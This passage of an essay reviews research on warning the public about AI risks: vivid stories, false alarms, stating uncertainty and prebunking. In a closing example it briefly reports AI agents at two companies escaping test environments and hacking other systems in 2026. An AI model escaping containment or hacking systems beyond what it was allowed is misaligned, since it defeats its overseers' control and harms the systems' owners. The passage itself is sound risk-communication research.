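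People may not need to fear catastrophe to support precautions. In dial tests in summer 2026, the consultancy Engagious found that participants backed six policies, such as a "kill switch" and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Conservatives preferred these specific policies to the idea of more regulation. It also found that "AI is making people dumber" was a weak message, because people who used AI did not think it was true of themselves.

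### Vivid stories and accurate beliefs

Stories are the clearest case of a conflict between moving people and informing them. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis, with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Participants read a short text about an AI risk, such as a faked video, a harmful chatbot or a biased face-recognition system. Some versions followed one victim, and others gave statistics on the problem's scale. All of them raised concern, but the stories raised it more, apparently because people found them more vivid.

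The most compelling story, about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented, while the others came from news reports. Ward's team says it is not judging whether more concern is good, and mentions the television series *Chernobyl* as a drama that may have gone too far.

A story about one victim shows that a harm can happen, but not how often it does. Newspaper readers who saw hundreds of reports of homicide and none of diabetes misjudged both causes of death. Trippenbach and colleagues nevertheless recommend vivid stories of present-day AI harms, regardless of how common the harm is. Such stories may win attention, but they would probably make people's estimates worse unless the writer also says how common the harm is.

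AI can now tailor such stories to each reader. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a system that helps people write about their own lives as if some distant event had happened. In two experiments, with 1,007 and 894 people, using the system made a risk feel 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations closer than an expert's story on the same subject did. The effect on policy views varied more. Compared with the expert's story, it was 0.54 for protecting satellites from cyberattack but only 0.16 for funding science.

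Nobody has tried the method on the risks of AI itself. It might well work, but its effect does not depend on whether a danger is real, so a campaigner could use it just as easily to make a phone mast feel threatening.

### What a false alarm costs the next warning

Exaggerating a risk may attract attention at first but make people less likely to heed later warnings. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter looked for this effect in American tornado records from 1986 to 2004. In 2009 they reported that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings after which no tornado came. Their analysis allowed for factors such as the storm's strength and the time of day. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. People who have sheltered several times when no tornado came seem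 less likely to shelter again.

Because this comparison is between places, something else about the areas with many false alarms could have contributed. In 2015 Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants decided night after night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, with advice from a forecasting system that sometimes recommended salt when no frost came. Slightly reducing the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast led people to follow the advice more and make better decisions.

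The two findings are compatible because giving a probability changes what counts as a false alarm. If a forecaster says "frost tonight" on ten nights and it freezes on three, the town will remember seven mistakes. If the forecaster had said "a 30 percent chance of frost" each time, three frosts would match the forecast. Giving a probability would also have helped with the Y2K bug, where critics judge the warning mostly by the disaster that didn't happen.

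Warnings about AI differ from both cases. A tornado warning expires within the hour, but a year without disaster doesn't disprove a warning that AI may one day cause extinction. Listeners therefore never get the regular feedback that helps people judge warnings. Shorter-term forecasts can fail in public, for example if AI doesn't remove a predicted share of office jobs by a certain year. After such a failure, people who think of AI as one hazard may also trust warnings about AI weapons less. Researchers have not tested whether a failed AI forecast has this effect.

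Experts also disagree about AI far more than forecasters disagree about frost, so a single probability would hide most of the uncertainty. Research on other topics suggests that warners could admit this without losing much trust. In five experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a plain figure, such as the number of unemployed, and others the same figure with its uncertainty. The 5,780 participants included readers of the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little. Most of the fall came when the researchers expressed the uncertainty in words, while a numerical range barely reduced trust.

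That is good news for people who give honest warnings, but it comes from an easier case. A range around an unemployment figure reflects the limits of a survey, whereas estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe run from near zero to 99 percent because experts disagree about how the world works. A reader who sees that spread could reasonably conclude that nobody knows. Experiments on AI warnings should compare how people respond to a single number, a range, and a short account of why experts disagree.

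### Can people learn to sort warnings?

Preparing people for false claims can also improve their judgement. In 2017 Daniel Jolley and Karen Douglas published two experiments on conspiracy theories about vaccines. Participants read arguments against the theories either before or after reading the theories, and then said whether they would vaccinate an imaginary child. The arguments increased willingness to vaccinate only when people had read them first. People seem to resist a false claim better when they already know what is wrong with it.

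Warning people about false claims in advance works only when the claims are predictable. The claim that every email written with a chatbot uses a bottle of water would have been a good candidate, but stories about runaway machines would not. A journalist who taught readers in 2023 that such stories are hoaxes would have been right about Facebook's bots and the drone, but would also have prepared them to dismiss the true reports of 2026.

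Teaching people to doubt can therefore make them more skeptical without making them better at telling true claims from false ones. Emma Hoes, who co-wrote the study of AI headlines, found signs of this with other colleagues in 2024. They tested fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation and news coverage of misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in true statements as well as false ones.

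A hypothetical example shows why the first result can mislead. Suppose people believe 60 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones, and after a course on misinformation they believe 50 percent and 20 percent. An organiser who counted only false claims would report that belief had fallen by a third. But people would have become much more sceptical, with the threshold c tripling from 0.14 to 0.42, and hardly any better at telling true claims from false ones, with d′ rising only from 0.78 to 0.84.

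Something similar has happened with games that teach players the tricks of people who spread false news. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed several studies of these games using signal detection theory. They found that players had mostly become more willing to call headlines false, whether or not they were.

### Advice for people who warn

Much of the practical advice that follows from this research rests on experiments about something other than AI.

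| Advice | Tested on AI warnings? | Evidence from other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Say which measure would reduce the danger and why it should work | Partly, by Johanna | Strong, mostly from health messages |
| Don't hold back a well-founded warning about future dangers for fear of distracting people from present ones | Yes, by Hoes and Gilardi | Not needed |
| Use a documented incident, not only an executive's opinion | Partly, in focus groups by Engagious | Limited |
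| Say how common the harm in a story is | No | Studies of judged causes of death |
| Give a probability or a range | No test of the effect on trust | Frost forecasts and official statistics |
| Include the main counterargument and answer it | Only without the answer, by AI Impacts | Limited |
| Refute a predictable false claim before people meet it, and confirm some true ones | No | Vaccines, for the first half only |

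A campaigner might want to write "AI will kill us all unless we act now." A more careful version would say that AI agents at two companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems in 2026. It would add that nobody knows whether companies could contain much more capable systems, and that experts' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe range from near zero to almost certain. It would then propose one measure, such as outside checks on how a company contains a new model, and explain which failures it would catch and which it might miss.

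The careful version of the warning would probably get less attention, and a campaigner who ranks messages by how compelling people find them would drop it. One reason to use it anyway is that a reader who later meets a sceptic will already have heard that experts disagree. Another is that if the catastrophe doesn't come, nobody can fairly say the campaigner promised it.

Leaving uncertainty out of a warning is easier to defend when the danger is close, well established and simple to avoid. People with a tornado on the edge of town need to move more than they need to weigh the evidence. Some AI harms are similar, such as scams that use cloned voices, where a bank can just tell customers to hang up and ring back on a number they know. Loss of control of AI is different because experts dispute the risk and readers are deciding which policies to support, which takes judgement more than speed.

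Campaigners and researchers could, at little extra cost, measure how a warning affects accuracy by asking people about a few sound and a few empty claims before and after they see it. If a warning about AI hacking made people believe both the documented incidents and an invented one, it would have spread alarm without improving judgement. A group that did not see the warning should answer the same questions, and everyone should answer them again some months later, because the effect of a single message can fade, as it did with the fictitious politician's statements about jobs.
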